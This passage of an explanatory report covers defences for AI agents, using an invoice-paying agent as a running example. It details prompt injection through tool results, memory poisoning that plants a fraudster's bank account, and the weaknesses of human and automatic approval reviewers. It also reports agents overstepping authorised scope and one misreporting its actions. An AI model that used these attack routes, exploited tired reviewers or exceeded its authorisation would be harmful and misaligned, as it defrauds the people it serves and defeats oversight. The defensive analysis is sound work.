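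They also provided very little protection in that test. Across 949 attempts, prompt injection succeeded 88.9% of the time with AgentWarden and 90.3% without. Sidik and Rokach explain that the hostile text arrives in tool results, which the system doesn't inspect. Another reason is probably that an attacker often needs the same tools as the user. In the banking tasks, where the agent has to be able to send money, 92.4% of attacks succeeded with or without AgentWarden.

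AgentWarden did better against requests for tools it always forbids, and blocked every call to the shell. Sidik and Rokach report that 92 of the 100 hostile tasks in their own trial were "neutralised", but the model itself refused 54 of these and AgentWarden blocked 38. The learning component, which they present as their main contribution, failed in production testing. It offered only a memory search for every type of task, so the system fell back on rules written by hand. In a separate comparison over 100 tasks, those rules alone reduced the average number of tools on offer from 13 to 5.8, and adding the learned policy reduced it to 4.5. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a short list of tools for each type of task, which the wholesaler could write without machine learning.

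### Permitted steps in a harmful order

The invoice agent's job includes reading suppliers' records and might include replying to their emails. But if it reads a record and then emails the contents to a stranger, it has leaked the supplier's data. Ordinary permissions can't distinguish these cases because they apply to one action at a time, so the wholesaler can only forbid all outgoing email or accept the risk.

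Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take account of everything the agent has done so far. They define an agent's path as a sequence of steps:

P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Each step has a type, an input and an output. The type can be a call to a model, a call to a tool or a delegation to another agent. Before the agent takes its next step, software outside it evaluates every policy j as a function:

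π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent's identity, P_i is the path so far and s\* is the step the agent proposes. Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. It might show, for example, that another agent has already read one side's confidential papers in a deal. The number is the probability that taking step s\* would break policy j. The same inputs must always give the same number, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision later.

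In these terms, ordinary access control is a simple policy that returns 0 or 1 based only on who the agent is and what type of action it proposes. A written instruction to the model makes a bad path less likely but doesn't block it, so it isn't a policy. The agent can still take that path, as one did at PocketOS.

The software combines the policies into one score, the probability that the step breaks at least one of them:

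v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − π_k)

The system lets the step through, pauses the agent (perhaps to ask a person), or blocks the step and ends the task, depending on the score. Blocking every step would prevent violations but make the agent useless, so Kaptein and colleagues aim for the most useful work possible while keeping the expected number of violations within a limit the organisation chooses.

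Suppose the wholesaler lets its agent answer suppliers' emails, and rates data for sensitivity on a scale up to 5. Emails and invoices get a 1 and bank details a 4. A message arrives that asks the agent to confirm the account details on file and to reply to a new address. The agent reads the message, looks up the bank details and proposes a reply. One policy from the paper scores any outgoing message by the most sensitive data read so far, divided by the top of the scale, which gives 4/5 = 0.8. Another rises with the length of the path. The agent has used two of the twenty tool calls it is allowed, which gives 0.1. Together:

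v = 1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.1) = 0.82

If the agent had read only the email before replying, the two policies would give 0.2 and 0.05, and v would be 0.24. A wholesaler that pauses the agent when v is above 0.5 would let the ordinary reply through and hold the dangerous one for a clerk.

The example also shows that the rule is blunt, because it depends on what the agent has read, regardless of what the message contains. "Thank you, we will pay on Friday" would also score 0.82 if the agent had looked up the bank details first. Paying an invoice involves those details, so the wholesaler would have to handle payments and correspondence as separate tasks or have the clerk approve nearly every email.

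Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments and acknowledge what is missing. The product they describe comes from Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work. Its scores indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has checked them against real violations. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, enough to pause the agent in this example even though no single policy raised much concern. If the agent writes and runs a script, the whole script may count as one step, hiding what happens inside it. Because the record of sensitive data covers only tasks in progress, bank details saved in the agent's notes could escape the rule next month unless the notes carry their own sensitivity label.

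### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, follows the data itself. It develops an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process, which for an invoice would go roughly as follows:

1. A "privileged" model sees the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no invoices. It writes a plan in the form of a short program.
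2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from the invoice, such as the amount, a "quarantined" model reads the text and returns that value. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, policies check the tool, the values and their tags, and allow or refuse the call.

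If the invoice contains a hidden order to replace the supplier's bank details, only the quarantined model reads it. That model can't call any tools, and the plan has no step for changing bank details. The tags also allow a less blunt email rule. A policy can block a message containing bank details if the recipient isn't allowed to read them, and still let the note about Friday through.

The protection against new steps comes from the system's structure, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves mathematically, for a formal model of such systems, that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that counts as trusted. But false data can still do harm inside a legitimate plan. The forged invoice could make the quarantined model return €42,000 instead of €4,200, and only a policy on payments would catch that.

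CaMeL is less useful when the right plan depends on what the agent reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of keeping planning strictly apart from data. If an invoice says "our terms have changed, see attached", an ordinary agent can open the attachment, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already provided for attachments. In a small test with one model, *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 210 attempts to extract a secret, while the agent still summarised nine out of ten harmless web pages properly. Summarising is an easy case, because the plan is the same whatever the page says. The paper notes that CaMeL's own evaluation found substantially larger losses in usefulness on tasks that depend on content.

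Better models seem to reduce the loss in completed tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used five models to test a version of CaMeL for teams of agents. They found that the loss tended to shrink as the models became more capable and was modest for the strongest. The original CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time, so data that one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next as part of its instructions. The new version sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, prompt injection succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with the new version. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% matters when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance, a hundred forged invoices would have an 18% chance of at least one success.

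CaMeLoT adds a check on the order of steps. CaMeL applies its policies at each tool call, so it may detect a forbidden step only after most of the work is done. Before a plan runs, CaMeLoT checks the possible routes through it against rules such as "no computer may be cut off from the network before the response team approves". If a route breaks a rule, the planning model receives that route as feedback and tries again. The check is conservative, so it also blocks some safe plans.

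One of its example rules forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Applied literally, the rule would stop the invoice agent from paying anyone, since every amount it handles comes from an invoice. The wholesaler would need a more specific policy, checked when the payment tool runs, that allows a payment only to the account on file and only up to the amount on the purchase order.

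## What does persistent memory change?

CaMeL's tags show where each value came from while a plan is running. If the invoice agent saves a value in its notes, the tag disappears unless the notes have a place for it. Similarly, wiping a sandbox's disk after each session doesn't erase the notes, because the wholesaler stores them elsewhere.

### Forms of memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort an agent's long-term memory by content into facts, records of past work and reusable procedures. They consider procedures the most serious to corrupt, because the agent carries them out, while a fact only informs its reasoning. In practice, agents keep this content in several places:

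- Saved user facts are short statements such as "totals in euros, please". ChatGPT puts all of them in the model's input, according to *Hidden in Memory* by Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026). The invoice agent's notes about suppliers work in much the same way.
- Instruction files contain standing orders that the harness loads at the start. Claude Code's is called CLAUDE.md.
- Searchable stores hold notes on past work, and the harness fetches those that best match the current request.
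- Shared workspaces are the folders, calendars and databases that people and agents both use. They outlast a session even if nobody thinks of them as memory, and in one 2026 incident agents improvised a shared store of notes for themselves.
- The saved state of a scheduled agent records where a recurring job stopped and what remains to be done.

### The life of one note

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, use, sharing and removal. Suppose that on 3 March a fraudster emails the wholesaler in the packaging firm's name, claiming that the firm has changed banks and giving the fraudster's own account number as the new one.

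Dash and colleagues describe four ways an entry gets written to memory. Someone may tell the agent to remember something, or its standing instructions may require it to save whatever looks relevant. The harness may condense a long session into a summary. Some agents also turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. Here the agent saves the new account number because it looks relevant, and anyone who can email the wholesaler can influence this step.

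The entry often changes in storage. Many systems merge notes on the same subject, and if they keep the newest value, the false number replaces the true one. The agent, the merging software and anyone with access to the folder can alter the note at this stage. The fraudster can't, but no longer needs to because the false number is already stored.

The harness's settings determine which notes reach the model at retrieval. Hermes, an open-source agent, loads a copy of its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The wholesaler's harness loads everything, so the false number is in the model's input every day.

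On 31 March, the real packaging firm sends an invoice for €4,200. The model treats the note containing the false account number as the wholesaler's own knowledge and proposes to pay that account. If the payment tool accepts account numbers from the model, the money goes to the fraudster. The agent then records the payment in a new note, which repeats the false number and makes it look better established. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of copying in all five memory systems it tested. If the warehouse's agent shares these notes, it has the false number too.

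### Why safeguards for single sessions weaken

Restarting an agent used to clear whatever had misled it. But Anthropic's engineers warn that an injection stored anywhere that persists between sessions loads again each time the agent starts. They compare this to an intruder in an ordinary break-in leaving behind a way to get back in.

The delay also makes the problem harder to detect. The agent saves a supplier's details on 3 March and pays a supplier on 31 March, and neither session looks wrong to a monitor that reads it alone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes harm that appears weeks later in an unrelated session, with nothing to detect in either session. Chu found no benchmark that tested such threats among the survey's 116 papers, which run to April 2026, but researchers have published several since.

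An agent can also keep using a permission after the task it was for has ended. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who plants a payment procedure in a new supplier's paperwork, marked as valid only until 30 June. If the agent saves the procedure without its end date, it may apply it to an invoice in July. The same error could happen with a genuine temporary procedure.

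An agent may follow a withdrawn rule even when its memory system has correctly marked that rule as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems a withdrawn rule and its replacement, then had nine models act on whatever the systems returned. Two systems returned both rules, one of them only after the researchers changed a default setting. Both systems always ranked the withdrawn rule first, and the agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The systems had marked the old rule as invalid, but they didn't pass the mark to the model. When the researchers filtered out marked rules before the model saw them, unsafe actions fell to zero.

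That filter works only if the mark exists. When Shen and colleagues supplied the rule change as ordinary text, three of the systems never recorded that the old rule had lapsed. A fourth sometimes recorded it but didn't make the mark available to the application.

### How often does memory poisoning work?

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or harmful content into an agent's memory so that it affects a later session. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier study, MINJA, stored over 95% of its entries and succeeded in 70% of its attacks, but under idealised conditions. Later studies used more varied set-ups. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gave agents a simulated week of office email and meetings. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) used the set-up most similar to the invoice agent, with 60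 simulated sessions of a back-office assistant that handles companies' payment accounts and contacts.

| Study | Set-up | Bad entries stored | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Six models, entries meant to change a later action | 6.5–97% | 3–66% of attempts, if the later request was related |
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw and Hermes with one model, 3,240 cases | 34% and 67% | About 5% and 43% of attempts |
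| Torres and colleagues | Five memory systems, four models | About 98% | About 60% |
| Chen and colleagues | 24 combinations of harness, memory and model | 84% | 50% of attempts |
| Yang and colleagues | Five memory systems, one model, several tasks in a row | 61–99% | 15–46% of runs, at least once |
| Motwani | Six models, no defence | 6–100% | 2–93% of planted entries |

Much of the variation comes from the model. In Motwani's test, Llama 4 Maverick saved something from all 108 hostile documents, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so from six. The software around the model matters too. Dash and colleagues say Hermes had higher rates because it readily saves things and automatically loads them. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 saved nearly every planted memory in a harness modelled on OpenAI's own, but fewer in harnesses modelled on Anthropic's and Google's.

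Test conditions differ from real use in ways that could make attacks look either more or less effective. Dash and colleagues often gave the model the hostile text directly, labelled as untrusted, when a real agent would have fetched it with a tool. Most of the tests also began with little in memory. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about fifty ordinary conversations, planted content affected at most about 5% of later tasks, and none with one system. But 45% of runs with another system still went wrong at least once. Motwani's hostile texts were simple and did not adapt to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

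In the only check on live products, which was small, Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three web assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. The attacks had been chosen because they already worked in the laboratory, so the results confirm that the problem exists outside it but don't show much about how common it is. For the wholesaler, the table mainly shows that the same email could be harmless with one combination of model and memory and expensive with another.

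### Keeping bad entries out

The easiest control is to restrict what the agent may save. The wholesaler could replace free-form notes with a form that has fields for billing frequency and preferred language, but none for bank accounts. But the agent would then forget useful things the form has no field for, such as a supplier's habit of sending corrected invoices a day later.

A more flexible system judges each proposed entry. In the strictest version tested by Torres and colleagues, a model scores the entry from 0 to 1 on seven questions. Ordinary software rejects it outright if the score for harmlessness is below 0.6. Otherwise it calculates

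F = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × N

where C is the average score for the sensitivity of the content and the trustworthiness of the source, and N is the average for four lesser questions, such as whether anyone can verify the entry. It rejects the entry if F is below 0.4. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first.

Under this policy, the share of bad entries that got through fell to an average of 15% with three of the four models, but was still 77% with the fourth, a small Llama model. The researchers then added a second check, which screens entries when the agent retrieves them. Together, the two checks brought the attack success rate below 12%, or 20% with Llama, and made the agents' answers only slightly less accurate. However, Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence, and *MemPoison* (2026) reports that checks made when entries are written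 to memory weaken sharply against anything beyond simple, direct corruption.

The false bank detail is hard to detect because nothing about it looks hostile. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors built for prompt injection. The best caught 84% of the more obvious attacks but only 42.5% of those that resembled legitimate content. A check strict enough to reject every change of bank account would also reject the genuine ones. The January paper on health-record agents reports the same problem with trust scores, where a badly chosen threshold either blocked every entry or missed the subtle attacks.

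Separate memories for different users and tasks limit how far a bad entry can spread. In four of the five systems Yang and colleagues tested, content planted during one kind of work also affected other kinds, though less often. This supports giving the payments agent and the correspondence agent separate notes, although none of these studies measured separation as a defence. With separate notes, however, each agent has to learn for itself that a supplier has moved or changed its billing cycle.

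### Origin, expiry and review

A record of origin attaches a source to each memory entry, such as "email received 3 March". The record has to survive rewriting, because an agent usually saves a document in its own words and the resulting note looks like the agent's own knowledge. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) therefore proposes that a note based on untrusted content should remain untrusted however often the agent rewrites it.

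Motwani tested how much such records help. When the model could see the labels but was free to ignore them, planted entries succeeded at most 1% of the time with four models, 15% with GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% with Llama. In a stricter version, the harness refused to act on an untrusted value until the user confirmed it. Planted entries then never succeeded with five of the models, and succeeded 4.7% of the time with Llama. The Llama successes all happened because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. When that user approved half of them, Llama's rate rose to 15%. A company can't know how its next model will treat labels, so the harness should enforce them.

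This protection took some of the user's time. With no attacker present, the agents completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89 to 100% with no defence. Across the 105 requests, the extra time went mainly to 15 genuine facts that had arrived from outside, each of which needed one exchange with the user. The time required therefore depends on the number of new facts, not the number of requests. If twenty of the wholesaler's suppliers change banks in a year, the user answers twenty questions for about 4,800 invoices, a rate of 0.4%.

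Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer, but a clerk may look up the email of 3 March and read back the false number. To avoid this, the clerk has to call the packaging firm on a phone number the wholesaler already had.

When the harness merges notes, it must also keep trusted ones separate from untrusted ones. In the version with only labels, merging a user's answer with an old email made the answer untrusted too, so cautious models asked the user again. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 of the 155 questions sent to the user were about something the user had already supplied.

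Expiry dates limit how long a bad entry stays in memory. When Motwani deleted untrusted entries after 20 sessions, 1 to 4% of requests needed a deleted detail, in models that had previously lost nothing. If the invoice agent runs one session each working day, the false number would last four weeks, until about the time of the next invoice. A shorter limit would be safer but would delete more genuine facts before anyone used them. The experiment by Shen and colleagues shows that an expiry date on a permission works only if the harness checks it whenever the agent reads the entry.

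Anthropic's engineers expect that classifiers, small models that screen for hostile content, will need to check saved material at the start of each session, but they report no test of this for memory. The closest evidence comes from the retrieval screen that Torres and colleagues used, which requires an extra model call and can discard good notes. A clerk could also read the week's new notes, which takes longer but might catch a change of bank account that no software would flag.

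### Undoing a false bank detail

Suppose the wholesaler had none of these controls, and its payment tool accepted any account number. The agent pays the fraudster €4,200 on 31 March and again on 30 April. On 8 May, the packaging firm phones to ask about its unpaid invoices. The wholesaler has lost €8,400, and correcting the agent's memory won't recover the money.

If a clerk deletes the note of 3 March, the same number remains in the agent's records of both payments. In Motwani's test, the researcher withdrew every hostile document at the end of the run. Between 67 and 93% of the planted entries that the agents had saved remained when entries had no origin labels, and none remained when they did. But the labels applied to whole sessions, so withdrawing a document could also remove good notes from the same session, and Motwani did not measure how many.

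Chen and colleagues did measure that loss. They asked agents to clean up their own memories and found that 86.3% of the attempts removed the harmful content, but only 56.1% did so while keeping every good memory the test required. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memory, uses a score that reflects both aims:

recovery = harmonic mean of E and U, × R

E is the share of bad content removed, U is the share of useful memory kept, and R measures how well the repair prevents the bad content from coming back. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. In a test with 30 bad entries, the best of seven procedures deleted entries by their recorded source and scored 0.64. A procedure that relied on detecting suspicious content scored 0.036. The best procedure used memorywire's own records of origin, so its developers had an interest in the result, but Motwani's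 findings are consistent with it.

The wholesaler could instead restore a 2 March copy of the notes. That would remove every trace of the false number, but also nine weeks of genuine notes. If those made up half of the useful memory, U would be 0.5 and the score at most 0.67. The email is still in the mailbox, and unless someone removes it, the agent may read it and save the false number again. If the wholesaler has records of each note's origin, it can restore the old copy and then add back later notes from sources it trusts.

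Keeping bank details out of the agent's notes would avoid most of this trouble. If the payment tool looks up the account on file, the false note can't redirect a payment. The note could still do harm if a clerk asked the agent to update the supplier records from its notes, because the false number would then become the account on file. Changes to that record therefore need their own check, outside the agent.

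### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

After the fraud, the wholesaler will want to keep the false note, the email and the payment records for its bank, its insurer and the police. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to keep personal data accurate and hold it no longer than its purpose requires, and people can often demand that their data be deleted. Personal data includes the names and phone numbers of contacts in the agent's notes and a sole trader's account number, but not normally a large company's.

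Some of the memory systems that Shen and colleagues tested delete or overwrite old entries, which removes personal data but also destroys the evidence of what the agent believed when it made a payment. Others mark old entries as invalid but keep them, which helps investigators but leaves the personal data in the store, where the agent may keep using it.

The GDPR allows some room between deleting data and keeping it in use. The right to deletion does not apply where an organisation needs the data for a legal claim. When somebody disputes the accuracy of their data, the organisation may have to restrict it, which means storing it but making almost no other use of it. Marking a note as invalid comes close to this if the harness enforces the mark every time the note is read. It is safer to move the false note and the record of its origin to a separate store that the agent cannot read, limit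 access to a short list of people, and set a date for deletion. The audit log needs its own retention limit.

Deletion also has to reach copies. If a sole trader asks the wholesaler to erase their details, the agent's summaries and merged notes may still contain them. The records of origin that help trace a false entry will also help find these copies. Backups are easier to forget, and restoring a copy of the memory from 2 March would bring back everything the wholesaler has erased since. The wholesaler therefore needs a list of those deletions, containing as little personal data as possible, to reapply after every restoration.

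## When does human approval make an agent safer?

Several of the controls described so far leave the final decision to a person, so the protection depends on what that person decides. At an approval gate, an action waits until a person or an automatic reviewer allows it.

### How an approval gate works

The harness checks each proposed action against rules about what needs approval. Claude Code originally required approval for writing files, running shell commands and using the network, but not for reading files. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex requests approval only for actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Software outside the model has to enforce the rules, since a written instruction alone did not stop the agent at PocketOS.

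*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes showing the reviewer the action, the agent's reason for it and its likely effects, and letting the reviewer change the action as well as approve or refuse it. Real prompts often show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically.

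An approval may cover one action or every similar action from then on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users have either switched off the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. About half of those who use the command-line version have written standing permissions, many of which allow any Python script. An agent can do almost anything with a Python script, so these permissions leave little for the approval gate to block. At the wholesaler, each approval should cover one payment of a stated amount to a stated account, and a change to either should require a new approval.

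If nobody answers an approval request, the safe default is for the agent not to take the action. In scheduled runs of Claude Code, an unanswered prompt waits until someone opens the session, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Waiting does little harm when the action is paying an invoice due in thirty days. It could do more harm if the agent has already deleted an old supplier record and needs approval to write the new one, so the harness should require approval before the first of two linked steps.

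### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of the tool's requests, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily show that users were careless.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. A reviewer who approves 93% might have refused all 10 harmful requests and 60 others that they wanted done differently. But someone who refuses 70 requests at random also approves 93%, and stops fewer than one harmful request on average. To tell these reviewers apart, we need to know what share of the harmful requests each one refused.

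Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Developers at work might do better, because the testers had no project of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support a switch to automatic review. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers' stakes didn't change.

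Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but users evidently read the plans. Plans also come up much less often than permission prompts, and each one describes a whole piece of work.

Asking less often can therefore protect a reviewer's attention. Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84%, which would reduce a session's sixty prompts to about ten. The reviewer would then stay in the early part of the session, when the testers were more attentive, although they missed most dangerous commands even then.

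Experienced users reduce the number of prompts by turning on automatic approval more often. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. This suits a developer who can undo a bad edit, but not a clerk whose invoice agent may send a payment before the clerk can interrupt it.

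### Why reviewers miss errors

People tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect decades of research on this and related problems to AI agents. A reviewer has to understand the agent's plan, the action and its possible consequences, usually while doing other work.

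In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases, even though the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking a reviewer "are you sure?" would add very little.

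Time and skill made more difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure seemed to help briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but on this evidence the wholesaler has little reason to expect a fraud in March to keep its clerk alert until autumn.

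Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of a security incident or bad practice involving agents were more likely to report this than those who didn't (70% versus 43%), even after the researchers accounted for how often and how long they had used agents.

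A clearer display of an agent's work can also leave reviewers little more accurate than before. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a redesigned display with twelve participants. They found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier test, an agent buying a pizza reported that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed the report although the cart held only two. A clerk who approves payments should therefore see the purchase order and account number directly from the database, rather than the agent's description of them.

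Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when a reviewer gets tired. The chance that the reviewer judges an action correctly after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, right half the time by the 50th and right a fifth of the time from the 65th. In a simulation with 125 deliberately difficult actions, sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending the riskiest-looking 64% let through 42%. The result follows from the assumed curve, which Turan has not fitted to real people. Anthropic's testers did get worse in the same way, but they started far below perfect.

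### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a separate model that judges an action before the harness runs it. Since August 2026, Anthropic has made one the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing those in the project folder.
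2. A quick check looks at everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick check objects, the model reasons through the case and makes the final decision.
4. If the answer is no, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the tool results, which might contain hidden instructions.

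In Anthropic's tests, this process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are overeager:

- harmless actions stopped: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40
- overeager actions stopped: 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8
- overeager actions missed: 10 × 0.17 ≈ 2

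About five in six stops are mistakes, even with such a low error rate, because harmless actions are much more common than overeager ones. Most of these mistakes require only a second attempt. The quick check alone would miss fewer than one of the ten overeager actions, but it would stop about 850 harmless ones. Adding the slower step prevents about 800 of those false alarms but lets about one more overeager action through.

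The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only nine misses in a sample of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic found that the reviewer usually identified the danger in the actions it missed, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to them. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

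The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, far more than the testers refused. It missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those, so having a tired person check the commands it let through would have added almost no protection.

OpenAI combines an automatic reviewer with a sandbox. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at the company, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The reviewer judged the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. Without the reviewer, the user would have faced 720 prompts. In a test on invented cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer can be misled and does not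 check actions inside the sandbox, even harmful ones.

An independent test produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on routine maintenance tasks. The agents' automatic reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old test files, and it proposed deleting a colleague's.

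The actions in this test looked ordinary and were wrong only because of whose files they touched, whereas Anthropic's testers saw plainly dangerous commands. The test was also harsh, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that neither the user nor any tool output had mentioned. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the reviewers missed only 8 to 26% of the same actions and blocked 2 to 3% of legitimate ones, down from 10 to 42%. When the agents received the limits and started again, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Using stronger models as reviewers did not consistently improve the results.

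A payment to a fraudster's account can look ordinary. If the agent's instruction is "Pay the March invoices", an automatic reviewer has nothing to check the payment against. "Pay invoices that match a purchase order, and only to the account on file" provides a rule to check, and ordinary software can enforce most of it without a model.

### Which actions need a person?

"Ask about anything risky" is too vague to serve as a rule. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The wholesaler should decide in advance which actions go to a person, based on four things:

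- whether anyone can undo the action
- how much money or data is at stake
- whether it affects anyone outside the company
- whether the reviewer knows enough to judge it

Developers seem to want approval gates in similar places. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when its automatic reviewer is on.

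For the invoice agent, the rules might look like this:

| Action | What could go wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or look up a purchase order | Little, if the data stays inside | No approval needed |
| Pay up to €5,000 to the account on file, matching a purchase order | A small payment for goods that never arrived | Ordinary software checks the match |
| Pay more than €5,000, or more than the purchase order | A large loss that may be permanent | A clerk who can check the delivery |
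| Change a supplier's bank account | Every later payment goes to a fraudster | A clerk, after phoning the number on file |
| Email bank details to a new address | A leak that nobody can reverse | A clerk |
| Run a script that edits the supplier database | Damage to many records at once | An IT contractor, because a clerk can't read the script |

Suppose one invoice in twenty is too large or doesn't match its purchase order. Out of 400 invoices a month, the clerk would review 20, plus one or two changes of bank account. That is about one request each working day instead of twenty. At five minutes each, the requests would take less than two hours a month, which leaves time for phone calls.

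Before approving a change to a supplier's bank account, the clerk should see the old and new numbers side by side, the email requesting the change and the phone number already on file. If the clerk is away, the request can go to a colleague after two days. Until someone answers, the old account stays in place and the agent holds payments to that supplier.

### Too many requests, and who gets the blame

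The wholesaler has one agent with a modest workload. A company whose agents make 10,000 requests a day would need about 28 hours of reviewing time each day, even at ten seconds per request. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents that work for hours without a break can't depend on people in this way.

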